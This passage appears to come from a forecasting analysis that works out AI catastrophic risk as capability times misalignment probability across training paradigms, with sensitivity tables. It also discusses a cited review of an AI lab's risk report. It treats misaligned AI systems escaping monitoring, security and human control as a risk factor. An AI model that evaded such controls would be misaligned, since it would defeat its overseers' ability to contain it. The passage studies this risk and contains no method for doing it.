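| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.101 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.061 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

In the second row the forecaster is certain of B, and in the third row A and the newer approaches are equally likely. Both rows have an average c of 0.6 and an average m of 0.15, so the shortcut gives the same answer for each. The correct total is a third higher in the third row, because half of that row's probability is on the paradigm with the highest c and the highest m.

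The weight on newer approaches affects the risk estimate most. Moving 0.1 of weight from A to B raises the original total by less than 0.01, while moving it from A to the newer approaches raises it by 0.021. So the evidence on continual learning and judged tasks matters more for the estimate than the debate over whether RL creates or elicits abilities, unless that debate changes m a lot.

The values of c depend on the forecaster's timeline. If the AI Futures Project is right, any leading system will almost certainly be dangerous by the end of 2030. Setting every c to 1 raises the total to 0.16 and removes the averaging error, because c no longer varies. Someone with Erdil's timeline might instead halve all three values of c, which would reduce the total to 0.058.

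There is some evidence that c for today's methods is not small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because crossing a warning threshold is different from causing a catastrophe, a full risk estimate would need another factor for the chance that monitoring, security and human control fail to contain a misaligned system. That factor could also differ between paradigms.

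The overall level of m is the least certain input. Doubling every m doubles the total to 0.231, and halving every m gives 0.058, a wider range than any of the weights in the table produce. Doubling m only for newer approaches adds 0.068, compared with 0.003 for A. A forecaster with limited time should therefore first study what would make a continually learning system misaligned, even though today's evidence is mostly about pretraining and RL.
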